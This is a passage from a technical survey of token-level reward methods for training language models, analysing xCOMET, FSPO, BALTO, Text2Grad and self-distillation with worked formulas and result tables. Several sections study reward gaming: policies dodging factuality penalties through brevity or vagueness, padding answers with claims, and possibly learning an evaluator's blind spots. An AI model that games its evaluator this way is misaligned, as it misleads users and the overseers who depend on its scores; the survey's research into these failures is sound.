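A model trained on xCOMET's marks should score well on xCOMET. The other neural metrics, COMET22 and CometKiwi, belong to the same family, so they are not fully independent evidence either. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. They found that tuning a system with a metric weakens that metric's agreement with human judgment, and that the scores of individual translations are strongly distorted even when the evaluation uses a different but related metric. Their experiments covered filtering training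 data and choosing among candidate translations. Reinforcement learning optimizes a metric more directly than either, so their findings probably apply to it at least as strongly.

Human ratings bear this out in part. Two professional translators rated 200 of NLLB's English-to-German translations from 0 to 100:

| Training | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | COMET22 | CometKiwi | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
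| Fine-tuning only | 64.5 | 54.2 | 87.2 | 72.6 | 43.1 |
| xCOMET, one reward per sentence | 66.8 | 57.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 43.1 |
| xCOMET's spans, per token | 66.9 | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.2 | 42.6 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 | – | – | – |

The automatic scores in the table cover the whole test set. Token-level training scored clearly higher on COMET22 and CometKiwi, but the translators saw no advantage and BLEU fell slightly. On this test, the apparent benefit of knowing where the errors were shows up only in metrics related to the reward.

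Tower did better on a newer test with longer texts. Human raters gave the token-trained version an average of 82.6, 2.3 points above the sentence-trained one. It led in every length band, and its gains were clearest on the longest passages, where token-level training should in theory help most. Tower's BLEU and chrF scores, which are unrelated to xCOMET, also rose.

In English-to-French translation, token-level training on xCOMET's spans lowered chrF from about 67.6 to 60.1 while BLEU rose. This is odd because two measures of overlap with the same reference rarely diverge this much. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the training emphasized token-level features over character-level accuracy, but chrF showed no comparable drop in the German translations.

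Google has since used the method to train its released TranslateGemma models. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the token-level rewards came from AutoMQM, another detector of MQM errors, and from a model that marks spans for naturalness. The algorithm adds the resulting token advantages to advantages from whole-translation scores, then normalizes the sums across the batch. One of those scores is chrF, so a translation that scores well with the neural detectors still loses reward if it differs greatly from the reference. TranslateGemma uses the standard MQM weights, which brought no gain in Ramos and colleagues' comparison of maps, but it combines them with other rewards.

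### Keeping or flipping a sentence's credit

A program needs a source to check against to detect factual errors. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) used Wikipedia passages to check the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Li and Ng had observed that models trained to reason make more false statements than comparable models without that training. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not, and found that most of R1's errors came from a wrong intermediate step.

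Their method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), splits the reasoning into sentences. A verifier called HHEM-2.1 gives each sentence $z$ a score $f(z)$: 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me check." The reward for the whole output is 1 for a correct final answer, or 0 for a wrong one, plus the average sentence score. GRPO turns this reward into an advantage $A$, and FSPO then adjusts it for each token according to the sentence it belongs to. Li and Ng list the cases separately, but their rule simplifies to

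$$\hat{A}_t = \begin{cases} f(z)\,|A| & \text{if } f(z) = \pm 1 \\ A & \text{if } f(z) = 0 \end{cases}$$

A supported sentence always gets positive credit and a contradicted one always gets negative credit. The rest of the answer affects only the size.

Suppose a model gives four answers to the same question. Three are entirely correct, and the fourth is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics." Each correct answer gets 1 for correctness and an average sentence score of 1, for a reward of 2. The flawed answer gets 0 for both, so its reward is 0. The advantages are +0.5 for each correct answer and −1.5 for the flawed one. FSPO keeps −1.5 for every word of the false second sentence and flips the first sentence to +1.5. The sentence about Warsaw therefore gets three times as much advantage in the flawed answer as it would in a correct one, which is hard to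 justify. Within the second sentence, "She" and "physics" get the same penalty.

If every answer in the group has the same reward, $A$ and every token's credit are zero. Li and Ng write that any supported or contradicted sentence guarantees a non-zero update even when the answer is wrong, but their formula doesn't guarantee this when the rewards tie.

They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics problems had no evidence to check, so training on them used ordinary GRPO. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 38.2% to 58.4% truthful answers on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA. In HaluEval-QA, the model picks the correct one of two given answers, so the test measures how well it recognizes false statements rather than how often it writes them.

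Most of that improvement could come from reinforcement learning in general. A more informative comparison is with a GRPO run that received the same verifier scores, but only as part of the whole-answer reward. FSPO outperformed that run on HaluEval-QA and a mathematics test. FSPO's outputs were about as long as those of plain GRPO and contained a larger share of supported statements, so the policy didn't reduce its errors simply by writing less.

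### Penalizing only the wrong words

A sentence can contain several facts, and a false one may occupy a single word. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, unsupported content made up 2.8% of the tokens in an answer to a financial question. When the model answered each question eight times, 94.7% of the groups of eight included at least one answer with unsupported content. A reward given only to fully supported answers would therefore penalize a great deal of correct text.

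Balanced token-level policy optimization (BALTO) uses a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as an evaluator to check each answer against the supplied documents. The evaluator splits the answer into claims that can be checked separately, judges each one, and copies the smallest wrong part of every false claim. A program then finds the copied text in the answer and maps it to tokens. If an answer states that revenue "declined by 11.4%" and only the figure is wrong, BALTO penalizes "11.4%". If the evaluator can't isolate the wrong part, the whole claim counts as wrong.

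Let $N^-$ be the number of wrong tokens and $N^+$ the number of tokens in supported claims. BALTO sets the advantages directly:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{wrong token} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{token in a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{any other token} \end{cases}$$

The correct part of a false claim gets 0. The positive and negative credits in an answer add up to zero, unless the answer has no supported claims. Then only the penalties apply. An answer with no errors gets no credit, so the policy can't earn anything by adding safe facts to it.

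For the two-sentence Curie answer, suppose the evaluator accepts the claims about Warsaw and the two prizes and marks "physics" as the error. With one wrong word and eleven supported ones, the credits per word are:

| Rule | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | She won two Nobel Prizes, | both in | physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| FSPO | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
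| BALTO | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0 | −1 |

If the evaluator marked "both in physics" instead, each of the three words would get −1 and each supported word +0.27. Longer marks still bring a larger total penalty, but the reward for supported words rises to compensate.

Own-token weighting gives BALTO a weakness. The opening "She won two Nobel Prizes," gets positive credit only when a false ending follows, so an opening that often leads to errors gets more positive credit than one that rarely does. Also, if the decisive choice was "both", as in the earlier example, a penalty on "physics" doesn't correct that choice directly, because "physics" comes later in the sentence.

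Li and colleagues offer two theoretical arguments for their rule. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the update has less variance than GRPO's, for a given pattern of rewards and marks, if

$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big] < T$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer. The count is squared, so a small share of wrong tokens isn't enough. If that share were always 2.8%, the guarantee would hold only for answers shorter than about 330 tokens. Their other argument is that GRPO's penalty for a rare bad answer grows without limit as good answers become more common. That is true of an idealized, infinitely large group. In groups of eight, which they used, one bad answer among seven good ones gets about −2.6 at most.

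The experimental evidence is stronger. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, where answers must rely on supplied documents, and on the financial questions in FinLLM-Eval. "Faithful" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported claims. "Informative" is the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer.

| Training | RAGTruth: faithful | RAGTruth: informative | FinLLM-Eval: faithful | FinLLM-Eval: informative |
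|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | – | 34.6 | – |
| DPO on corrected answers | 52.4 | 11.6 | 41.4 | 60.2 |
| GRPO, reward for error-free answers | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| GRPO, reward for the share of supported claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| FSPO | 73.1 | 84.9 | 59.4 | 82.0 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |

GRPO with the share of supported claims as its reward uses the same evaluator as BALTO but reduces the evaluator's judgments to one number. BALTO beats it by 6.4 points of faithfulness on RAGTruth, where BALTO's answers contain slightly less information, and by 0.8 points on FinLLM-Eval, where they contain more. Locating the errors helps, but a whole-answer score based on careful claim checking already gives most of the improvement over the untrained model.

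FSPO does much worse here than that whole-answer reward, the reverse of what Li and Ng found in their own comparison. Li and colleagues applied FSPO to claims instead of sentences, and its flipping rule may not work well for claims. When nearly all the claims in a flawed answer are true, flipping their credit gives that answer far more reward than penalty. The policy then learns to make many claims, some of them false, which fits FSPO's high informativeness and low faithfulness.

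Asking the evaluator to also mark the exact wrong words added only 3% to detection time and about 1% to each training step. Checking the claims takes more time, since reward calculation took about a third of the training time.

### Brief answers, padding and flattering the detector

A policy can avoid a factuality penalty by making fewer factual claims. This happened when Li and colleagues used GRPO to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to produce error-free answers. Faithfulness rose to 89.8% on RAGTruth and 82.0% on FinLLM-Eval, but only 21.3% and 23.3% of the answers had as many claims as before.

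The baseline for these percentages is at least 50%, not 100%. If the untrained model answered every question twice, random variation alone would give the second answer at least as many claims as the first in at least half of cases. BALTO's 57.9% with the larger model may therefore reflect no loss of information, whereas 21.3% certainly reflects a loss. BALTO didn't fully prevent a loss in the smaller model, which scored 42.1% on the financial questions.

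Changing BALTO's credits shows how the policy responds to each incentive. These results are for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval:

| Version of BALTO | Faithful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| No credit for supported claims | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| Half the balancing credit | 87.5 | 43.4 |
| Double the balancing credit | 90.2 | 54.1 |
| Fixed credit of +1 per supported token | 49.6 | 77.4 |
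| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 |
| 20% of wrong tokens go unmarked | 87.5 | 55.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens marked wrong | 76.5 | 43.4 |

With penalties alone, the policy made fewer claims. With a fixed +1 for every supported token, it made more claims, and about half of its answers contained an error. Both results fit the earlier calculations of how the rewards affect length. The balanced credits avoided both extremes. Extending the penalty to the whole false claim lowered both scores, which is direct evidence for marking only the smallest wrong part.

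False alarms did more damage than missed errors, but this is partly a matter of scale. Supported tokens far outnumber wrong ones, so mislabeling 20% of them creates many more incorrect labels than missing 20% of the errors. The result still matters because false alarms are the evaluator's main weakness. In a human check of 90 answers, the evaluator flagged 92.4% of the false claims, but only 81.3% of the claims it flagged were false. Within the claims it correctly flagged, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were actual errors.

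A policy might also learn which errors the evaluator overlooks. This is difficult to rule out, because the same evaluator supplied the rewards and measured faithfulness. After BALTO, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 98.4% on RAGTruth, above the 96.3% of Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model. Either intensive training on one narrow task or adaptation to the evaluator could explain the higher score.

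Two other checks didn't involve BALTO's own evaluator. On ConFiQA, whose documents deliberately contradict well-known facts, a program matched answers with the documents. BALTO scored 80.2, compared with 74.4 for GRPO rewarded for the share of supported claims. On RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, preferred the GRPO model's answers to BALTO's in only 37.2% of comparisons. With the smaller Qwen3 on financial questions, however, it preferred GRPO's answers 57.7% of the time. Neither check measures factual support in long answers, so the evidence for part of BALTO's advantage in faithfulness still depends on its own evaluator.

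Vagueness would be harder to notice than brevity. "Marie Curie won several scientific honors" is a supported claim, and counting claims gives it the same value as a statement that names both prizes. In an error-free answer, BALTO's credits would neither reward nor discourage the vaguer wording. A separate reward for answering the question, like FSPO's, discourages evasion when there is a known answer to match.

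### Criteria that apply to the whole answer

Many instructions include criteria about form as well as facts, such as "use only capital letters" or "do not use the word 'ride'". *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) presents a method for rewarding the tokens relevant to each criterion. A program or a judge model first decides whether the answer meets criterion $k$. The score $s_k$ is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. A second model, the discriminator, estimates each token's relevance to that criterion, $p_{k,t}$, from 0 to 1. The token's reward is $r_{k,t} = s_k\,p_{k,t}$.

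To train the discriminator, the researchers collected 62,714 examples and had a strong language model label the relevant text. Some of the answers broke a criterion because a model had rewritten a good answer with the smallest possible change. Others came from a model that never saw the criterion. The labels follow these rules:

| Kind of criterion | Answer meets it | Answer breaks it |
|---|---|---|
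| Applies to the whole answer ("use only capital letters") | Every token is relevant | Every token is relevant |
| Requires a particular element ("start with 'My Answer:'") | The element is relevant | No token is relevant |
| Forbids a particular element ("do not use 'ride'") | No token is relevant | The forbidden element is relevant |

The method then standardizes the rewards within each answer and averages over the $n$ criteria:

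$$A^{\text{tok}}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{r_{k,t} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for criterion $k$ over the tokens of that answer. The final advantage is the ordinary GRPO advantage plus half of this number.

If one token in a 100-token answer is the forbidden word, that token gets a credit of about −9.9 for that criterion and each other token gets about +0.1. The credits add up to zero, as in BALTO. The penalty grows with the square root of the answer's length, so a forbidden word in a 400-token answer gets about −20.

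When a criterion covers the whole answer, every token has the same relevance, so subtracting the mean gives each token a credit of zero. *Rubrics to Tokens* treats this as desirable, since the GRPO advantage still rewards or penalizes the answer as a whole. But the credits are zero only if the relevance scores are exactly equal. If the scores range from 0.97 to 0.99, dividing by their small standard deviation turns meaningless differences into full-sized credits, unless the implementation prevents it.

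The token-level signal also has nothing to mark when an answer leaves out a required element. In one example, an answer that should start with "My Answer:" starts with "Answer:", and the discriminator marks almost no tokens as relevant, so only the whole-answer score can penalize the omission.

Across three models and four tests of instruction following, the method met all of a prompt's criteria 2.5 percentage points more often than the strongest whole-answer rewards. It used 8.5% more computing time. The comparison of discriminators for Qwen3-4B is more revealing than the average gain:

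| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 | 46.5 |
| Equal (whole-answer reward) | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 | 47.3 |
| Discriminator trained on simple labels | 85.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 46.2 |
| Discriminator trained on the full labels | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 47.5 |

The simple labels came from a prompt that asked for relevant text without separating the types of criteria. On average, the discriminator trained on them did no better than equal weights. Random weights did much worse on two of the tests, so an unreliable detector can be worse than none.

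Performance also fell when the token-level advantage had more than half the weight of the GRPO advantage. Token credits only compare words within one answer, so the policy can't learn from them that another answer was better.

### An accurate detector that has yet to train a policy

FSPO and BALTO need documents to check against. The TokenHD detectors, which Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) built in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, need only the question and the solution. They look for reasoning errors, such as a wrong intermediate result, and give every token a probability of being wrong. Four language models labeled the training data, and Min and colleagues gave more weight to the models whose labels agreed better with those of stronger models.

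The detectors were tested against marks from GPT-5 and o3. For wrong solutions, the measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a detector marks most of the wrong tokens and few correct ones. For correct solutions, the measure is the percentage of tokens that the detector leaves unmarked.

| Detector | Text to check | F1 on wrong solutions | Unmarked in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | Mathematics by GPT-4o-mini | 63.6 | 94.8 |
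| TokenHD, 8 billion | Mathematics by GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 98.7 |
| o4-mini | Mathematics by GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 99.9 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion | Mathematics by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4 | 95.9 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion | Code by GPT-4o-mini | 49.4 | 99.0 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion | Code by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.4 | 94.7 |

The smallest version of TokenHD does almost as well as the largest on wrong solutions, and it would take little enough compute to run on every new answer. But even the 8-billion-parameter version marks about six tokens as errors in a correct 500-token solution, and each of them would be wrongly penalized. TokenHD also beats process reward models by 30 points or more, but the test gave every token in a step that step's score, so a process reward model could not single out a wrong word.

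Min and colleagues suggest that TokenHD could supply token-level rewards, but they have not trained a policy with it. They use it to choose the best of ten solutions and to point out errors for a model to correct. Neither use updates the model that writes the solutions, which reinforcement learning would do repeatedly.

The detector was trained only on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics, and its F1 fell by 23 points on Gemini's mathematics. Adding code by both models and mathematics by Gemini to the training data raised the score on Gemini's code from 22.4 to 68.2, but the score on Gemini's mathematics rose only from 41.4 to 42.5. As a policy trains, its text also drifts away from the text its detector was trained on and towards whatever the detector fails to mark.

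## Experiments that turn written critiques into span rewards

Most of the detectors described so far detect one kind of fault, and several need reference documents. A general language model can criticize an answer on any grounds a developer can describe in a prompt, and explain what is wrong. To train on a critique, a program has to connect it to particular words in the answer. Either the critic can quote the words it is criticizing, or the policy can reassess each word of its answer with the critique as input.

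### A critic that marks spans on request

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, added a second language model to PPO as a critic. Its prompt describes the task, gives three worked examples, and includes the policy's output and sometimes the reward that the output received. The critic picks out the spans that earned or lost that reward. Each token in a good span gets +1 and each token in a bad span gets −1. The reward on token $t$ is then

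$$r_t = \alpha_1 r_t^{\text{ex}} + \alpha_2 r_t^{\text{in}}$$

where $r_t^{\text{ex}}$ is the usual whole-answer reward, which is zero except on the last token, and $r_t^{\text{in}}$ is the critic's mark. The weight $\alpha_1$ was always 1, while $\alpha_2$ was 0.2 for writing positive text, 0.5 for avoiding toxic text and 0.1 for summarizing. The table shows results with GPT-2 large as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic.

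| Measure | PPO, final reward only | PPO with the critic's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 43.1% | 59.1% |
| Highest toxicity among 25 continuations, average | 0.218 | 0.133 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Summaries: preference score | 3.25 | 3.88 |
| Summaries: ROUGE-L | 22.1 | 20.2 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. ROUGE-L fell as the preference score rose, but the preference score comes from the reward model used to train the policy. More reassuringly, five human raters judged summaries of 200 posts and gave the policy trained with marks higher ratings for coverage, coherence and especially factual accuracy.

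The critic need not be stronger than the policy. When Llama 2 7B criticized its own text, the toxicity score fell to 0.176, compared with 0.276 for PPO alone. The advantage remained when Cao and colleagues counted the critic's computation in the training budget. On the same kind of test with GPT-2 large, the method reached a toxicity of 0.050, compared with 0.081 for the sentence-level rewards of Wu and colleagues.

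As a control, Cao and colleagues gave marks to random tokens, in about the same proportion as the critic did, and training went no better than without marks. They conclude that accurate credit assignment explains the gain. But randomizing the marks also removed the critic's overall assessment of each answer, since a toxic continuation received no more bad marks than a harmless one. That assessment was useful in itself, because on the toxicity task, training with only the critic's marks worked better than training with only the final reward. Placing the sum of the critic's marks on the last token would have kept the assessment and removed only the marks' positions.

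These marks can also change the goal of training, because they are not differences in a potential function. With $\alpha_2 = 0.2$, ten tokens in a positive span add 2 to the total, enough to cancel a final reward of −2. Cao and colleagues sometimes include the final reward in the critic's prompt because they wanted it to remain the real objective.

### From a critique to a list of numbers

In Text2Grad, Wang and colleagues train a smaller model to write the critiques, so that GPT-4o has to annotate only a fixed set of answers. GPT-4o first reasons about each answer. For a summary, it is prompted to check which key points the summary includes, what it leaves out and whether it misrepresents anything. GPT-4o then writes a one-paragraph critique and quotes up to two good phrases and up to two poor ones, all of which the critique must support. For code, the prompt also includes the test result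 and any error message.

The reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learns to reproduce these annotations as ordinary text. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it writes a critique $c$ followed by the list of quoted spans $\mathcal{A}$, and training minimizes

$$-\log p_\phi(c, \mathcal{A} \mid x, y)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Since the critique comes first, the choice of spans can build on it.

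A program then searches the answer for each quote, character by character, and finds the policy's tokens that cover the matching characters, so it doesn't matter that GPT-4o and the policy split text into different tokens. The program discarded quotes that did not appear in the answer, which were between 0.9% and 2.5% of GPT-4o's quotes, depending on the dataset.

Suppose the reward model praises "won two Nobel Prizes" in the false Curie sentence and objects to "both in physics". The token rewards are

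| Marie | Curie | won | two | Nobel | Prizes, | both | in | physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

PPO adds the KL penalty and calculates advantages from these numbers in the usual way.

The program extracts the numbers from the critique's text, and the only gradient is that of the policy's own token probabilities. Despite the method's name, no gradient passes through the critique. If the critique quoted the same words but wrongly explained that both prizes were in chemistry, the update would be the same. An explanation can help the reward model choose the right words to quote, but it gives the policy no information about what to write instead.

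In one of the paper's examples, a function has to check whether two strings of parentheses balance when joined in either order. The reward model quotes a faulty loop and explains that the code never tries the two orders. That explanation is nearly a solution, but the policy receives only numerical rewards, negative for the loop and positive for the rest of the code. The trained policy eventually wrote the missing check, which it had to discover by sampling.

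### Results on summaries, code and questions

Wang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of task. For summarization, the models summarized Reddit posts, and ROUGE-L is on a scale from 0 to 1. The code column shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over HumanEval, MBPP, and a version of each with more tests. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the policy's answers to those of a fixed reference model. ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

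| Training | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Code | AlpacaEval | ARC-Challenge | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1 | 22.6 | 80.5 | 6.87 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.195 | – | – | – | – |
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 7.01 |
| PPO, one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 | 82.7 | 7.43 |
| PPO, process reward model | 0.254 | 60.3 | – | – | – |
| Text2Grad, no reasoning before the labels | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 | 83.1 | 7.49 |
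| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 | 84.4 | 7.58 |

Text2Grad has the best score in every column, but some gains are smaller than Wang and colleagues report. They write that it beats PPO by 6.7 ROUGE-L points on summaries, but their table shows gains of 2.9 points over PPO and 6.7 over DPO. They also report a 3.6-point gain over PPO on HumanEval with extra tests, although the scores are 61.6 and 61.0, a difference of one problem out of 164. Most of the improvement on code comes from MBPP, where Text2Grad leads by 4.8 points on the original tests and 5.8 on the extended ones.

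Text2Grad again came first throughout with a different policy, Mistral-7B. It averaged 45.3 on code, compared with 42.9 for DPO, and scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 26.2. On summaries, it beat PPO by only one ROUGE-L point.

The experiments don't show how much of this comes from knowing where the faults are, because the two policies' rewards differed in source as well as in kind. PPO's reward model learned from the datasets' own preference data for summaries and questions, and from preferences based mainly on unit tests for code. Text2Grad's reward model learned from GPT-4o's critiques. There was no run with GPT-4o's marks added up into one score.

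The process reward model is a closer comparison in one respect, because GPT-4o supplied its labels too. GPT-4o divided each summary into sentences or clauses, and each program into blocks or statements, and labeled every part right or wrong. PPO did slightly worse with these rewards than with one score per answer, so dense labels from GPT-4o alone don't explain Text2Grad's results. Text2Grad's marks also express different judgments from these labels, since a summary can consist entirely of true clauses and still focus on unimportant details.

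Asking GPT-4o for spans directly, without reasoning or a critique first, tests the value of the explanation more directly. The resulting policy solved 59.2% of code problems, fewer than both PPO (62.5%) and the untrained model. It also scored lower than PPO on AlpacaEval, 28.6 against 32.4, but slightly higher in the other three columns. The same conversion from spans to token rewards can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the critic chose the spans.

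In the code labels, GPT-4o agreed with 84% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor when the annotations included reasoning, compared with 75% when they didn't. The reward model trained with reasoning also found fewer of the poor tokens, 71% against 78%. Its higher precision may explain why it produced the better policy despite missing more errors, which agrees with BALTO's finding that false alarms do more damage than missed errors.

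### How much of an answer to mark

Wang and colleagues also compared several ways of placing rewards in summaries:

| Rewards | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A label for most tokens | 0.196 |
| Quoted spans, with full weight only on nouns and verbs | 0.237 |
| Quoted spans from human feedback, equal weights | 0.286 |
| Quoted spans from GPT-4o, equal weights | 0.291 |

When about 70% of the tokens had labels, reinforcement learning barely improved on the fine-tuned model's 0.195. Many of those labels fell on verbs and function words. The word "in" in "both in physics" is neither good nor bad by itself, so a critic that has to judge it separately must guess, which adds noise to the advantages. When the critic quoted a few phrases instead, about 70% of the tokens were unlabeled and the results were much better.

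The attempt to concentrate credit on meaningful words also failed. Nouns and verbs in a quoted span got a reward of ±1, and other words got ±0.2. This would put less weight on words like "not" or "both", which can be the words that make a sentence false.

Human feedback scored half a point lower than GPT-4o's on 500 summaries. That gap is too small to rank the two, especially without a confidence interval. The comparison does show that the conversion also works for critiques written by people, who were the dataset's original source of feedback.

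### How readers can approve of marks that disagree

On the general questions, the reward model's marks agreed poorly with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had marked 46% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor, and the reward model marked only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. Yet Wang and colleagues report that three people who reviewed annotations for 100 answers judged 82% to be correct.

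Both results can be true because they measure different things. The first compares two lists of quotes, and the annotation prompt restricts quotes to the most important phrases. An answer to one of these questions is about 276 tokens long and may have half a dozen weak phrases. If GPT-4o quotes two and the reward model quotes a third, their lists have no tokens in common. A person judging the third phrase alone may still agree that it is weak.

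Agreement falls further when the two models mark the same error with different boundaries. If GPT-4o marks "physics" and the reward model marks "both in physics", only one of the three marked tokens matches. Of the 528 poor spans that the reward model quoted, 167 matched one of GPT-4o's exactly and 274 matched one partly.

The human reviewers judged only the spans that the reward model quoted, not the faults it missed. A model that quoted one obvious mistake per answer and ignored five others could get full approval. The 82% approval figure also combines good and poor spans. The reward model was more precise about the good ones, at 66%, so approval of the poor spans alone may have been lower.

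Wang and colleagues also argue that missed faults do less harm in training than wrong marks, but many of the marks here may be wrong. GPT-4o would have given 0 or +1 to more than half of the tokens that received −1, and nobody measured how many of those penalties a careful reader would agree with. On code, where errors are easier to establish, the reward model's poor marks were 84% precise and reviewers approved 94% of the annotations.

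### Letting the policy read the feedback

Text2Grad discards the explanation before it updates the policy. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to use it without asking anyone for quotes. The policy writes an answer, receives feedback $f$, and then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the same answer if it had known the feedback from the start. The advantage of a token is the change:

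$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, the prompt is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and Qwen3-8B writes one that includes $n$. The feedback is "Don't include n," which doesn't mention a line or a token. When the model rescores its code with this feedback in the prompt, the token probabilities fall at the mistake and hardly change elsewhere.

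Suppose a policy assigns "both" a probability of 0.5 in the Curie sentence. With the critique that the second prize was in chemistry added to its context, that probability might fall to 0.05, which gives "both" an advantage of $\log(0.05/0.5) \approx -2.3$. The advantages of the first six words would stay near zero. Training also compares the probabilities of the other possible tokens at each position, so if the probability of "one" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the policy learns to write "one" as well as to avoid "both".

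Training treats the rescored probabilities as fixed targets, so the update still doesn't send a gradient through the feedback. Unlike in Text2Grad, the content of the feedback now affects the direction and size of the change at every token. Rescoring an existing answer is also much faster than generating one, because the model can process all the answer's tokens in parallel.

Hübotter and colleagues used error messages and failed tests as feedback to raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6 programming problems to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Their method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers. Later work used written feedback. In a comparison run in *MulFeRL* (2026), the model rescores its answer given comments from GPT-4o. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a written reflection to the prompt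 before rescoring.

### Do the changes fall on the errors?

Per-token scores are useful only if they differ where the answer goes wrong. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this for reasoning problems in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. A common form of self-distillation puts the correct solution in the prompt when the model rescores a wrong answer. They argue that this often fails because comparing two long derivations takes reasoning, and a model that only assigns probabilities to existing text never makes that comparison. They instead have a model first write a critique with access to the correct solution. Each item in the critique quotes a wrong sentence and explains why it is wrong. The policy then rescores its answer with the critique in its prompt instead of the solution.

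To compare the two, they calculate two quantities for each token, where $b$ is the added text, either a solution or a critique:

$$\text{KL}_t(b) = \text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, b, y_{<t})\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$$\Delta_t(b) = \log P(y_t \mid x, b, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The KL term measures how far the added text shifts the model's predictions in any direction, and it should be large at an error. The second quantity, $\Delta_t$, is the change for the token the model wrote, and it should be negative at an error. They then subtract from each quantity the value obtained with a solution or critique for a different problem, which removes the effect of adding more text to the prompt.

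They average each quantity over the 20 tokens after the first wrong sentence and compare this average, $\bar{s}_{\text{err}}$, with averages $\bar{s}_k$ over similar stretches that follow earlier, correct sentences:

$$Z = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{err}} - \text{mean}_k\,\bar{s}_k}{\text{sd}_k\,\bar{s}_k}$$

A score near zero means the model reacts to the error no more than to the rest of its answer. One test used ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. The model that wrote each solution rescored it, and GPT-5 wrote the critiques without access to the human marks.

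| Model | Text in the prompt | Shift at the error (should be positive) | Change for the written tokens (should be negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct solution | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Critique | +1.25 | −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct solution | +0.27 | −0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Critique | +0.80 | +0.13 |

The critiques clearly focus the models' reaction on the human-marked step. It is less certain that they push in the right direction, because the mathematics model became slightly more likely to write what it had written. When Maniparambil and colleagues excluded the tokens quoted in the critique, the change was negative for both models. Language models tend to repeat text from their prompts, so quoting an error can make it more probable, which works against a method meant to suppress it. Maniparambil and colleagues regard the correct solution as having no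 effect, although its scores in the last column are negative for both models.

Their larger tests used errors that one language model had found and two others had confirmed. The problems were logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and mathematics at two levels of difficulty. Each cell shows the shift at the error, then the change for the written tokens, for Qwen3-1.7B:

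| Text in the prompt | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17, +0.11 | +0.14, −0.14 | +0.07, +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75, −0.62 | +0.99, −0.90 | +0.78, −0.54 |
| The model's own critique | +0.16, −0.07 | +0.25, −0.14 | +0.18, −0.07 |

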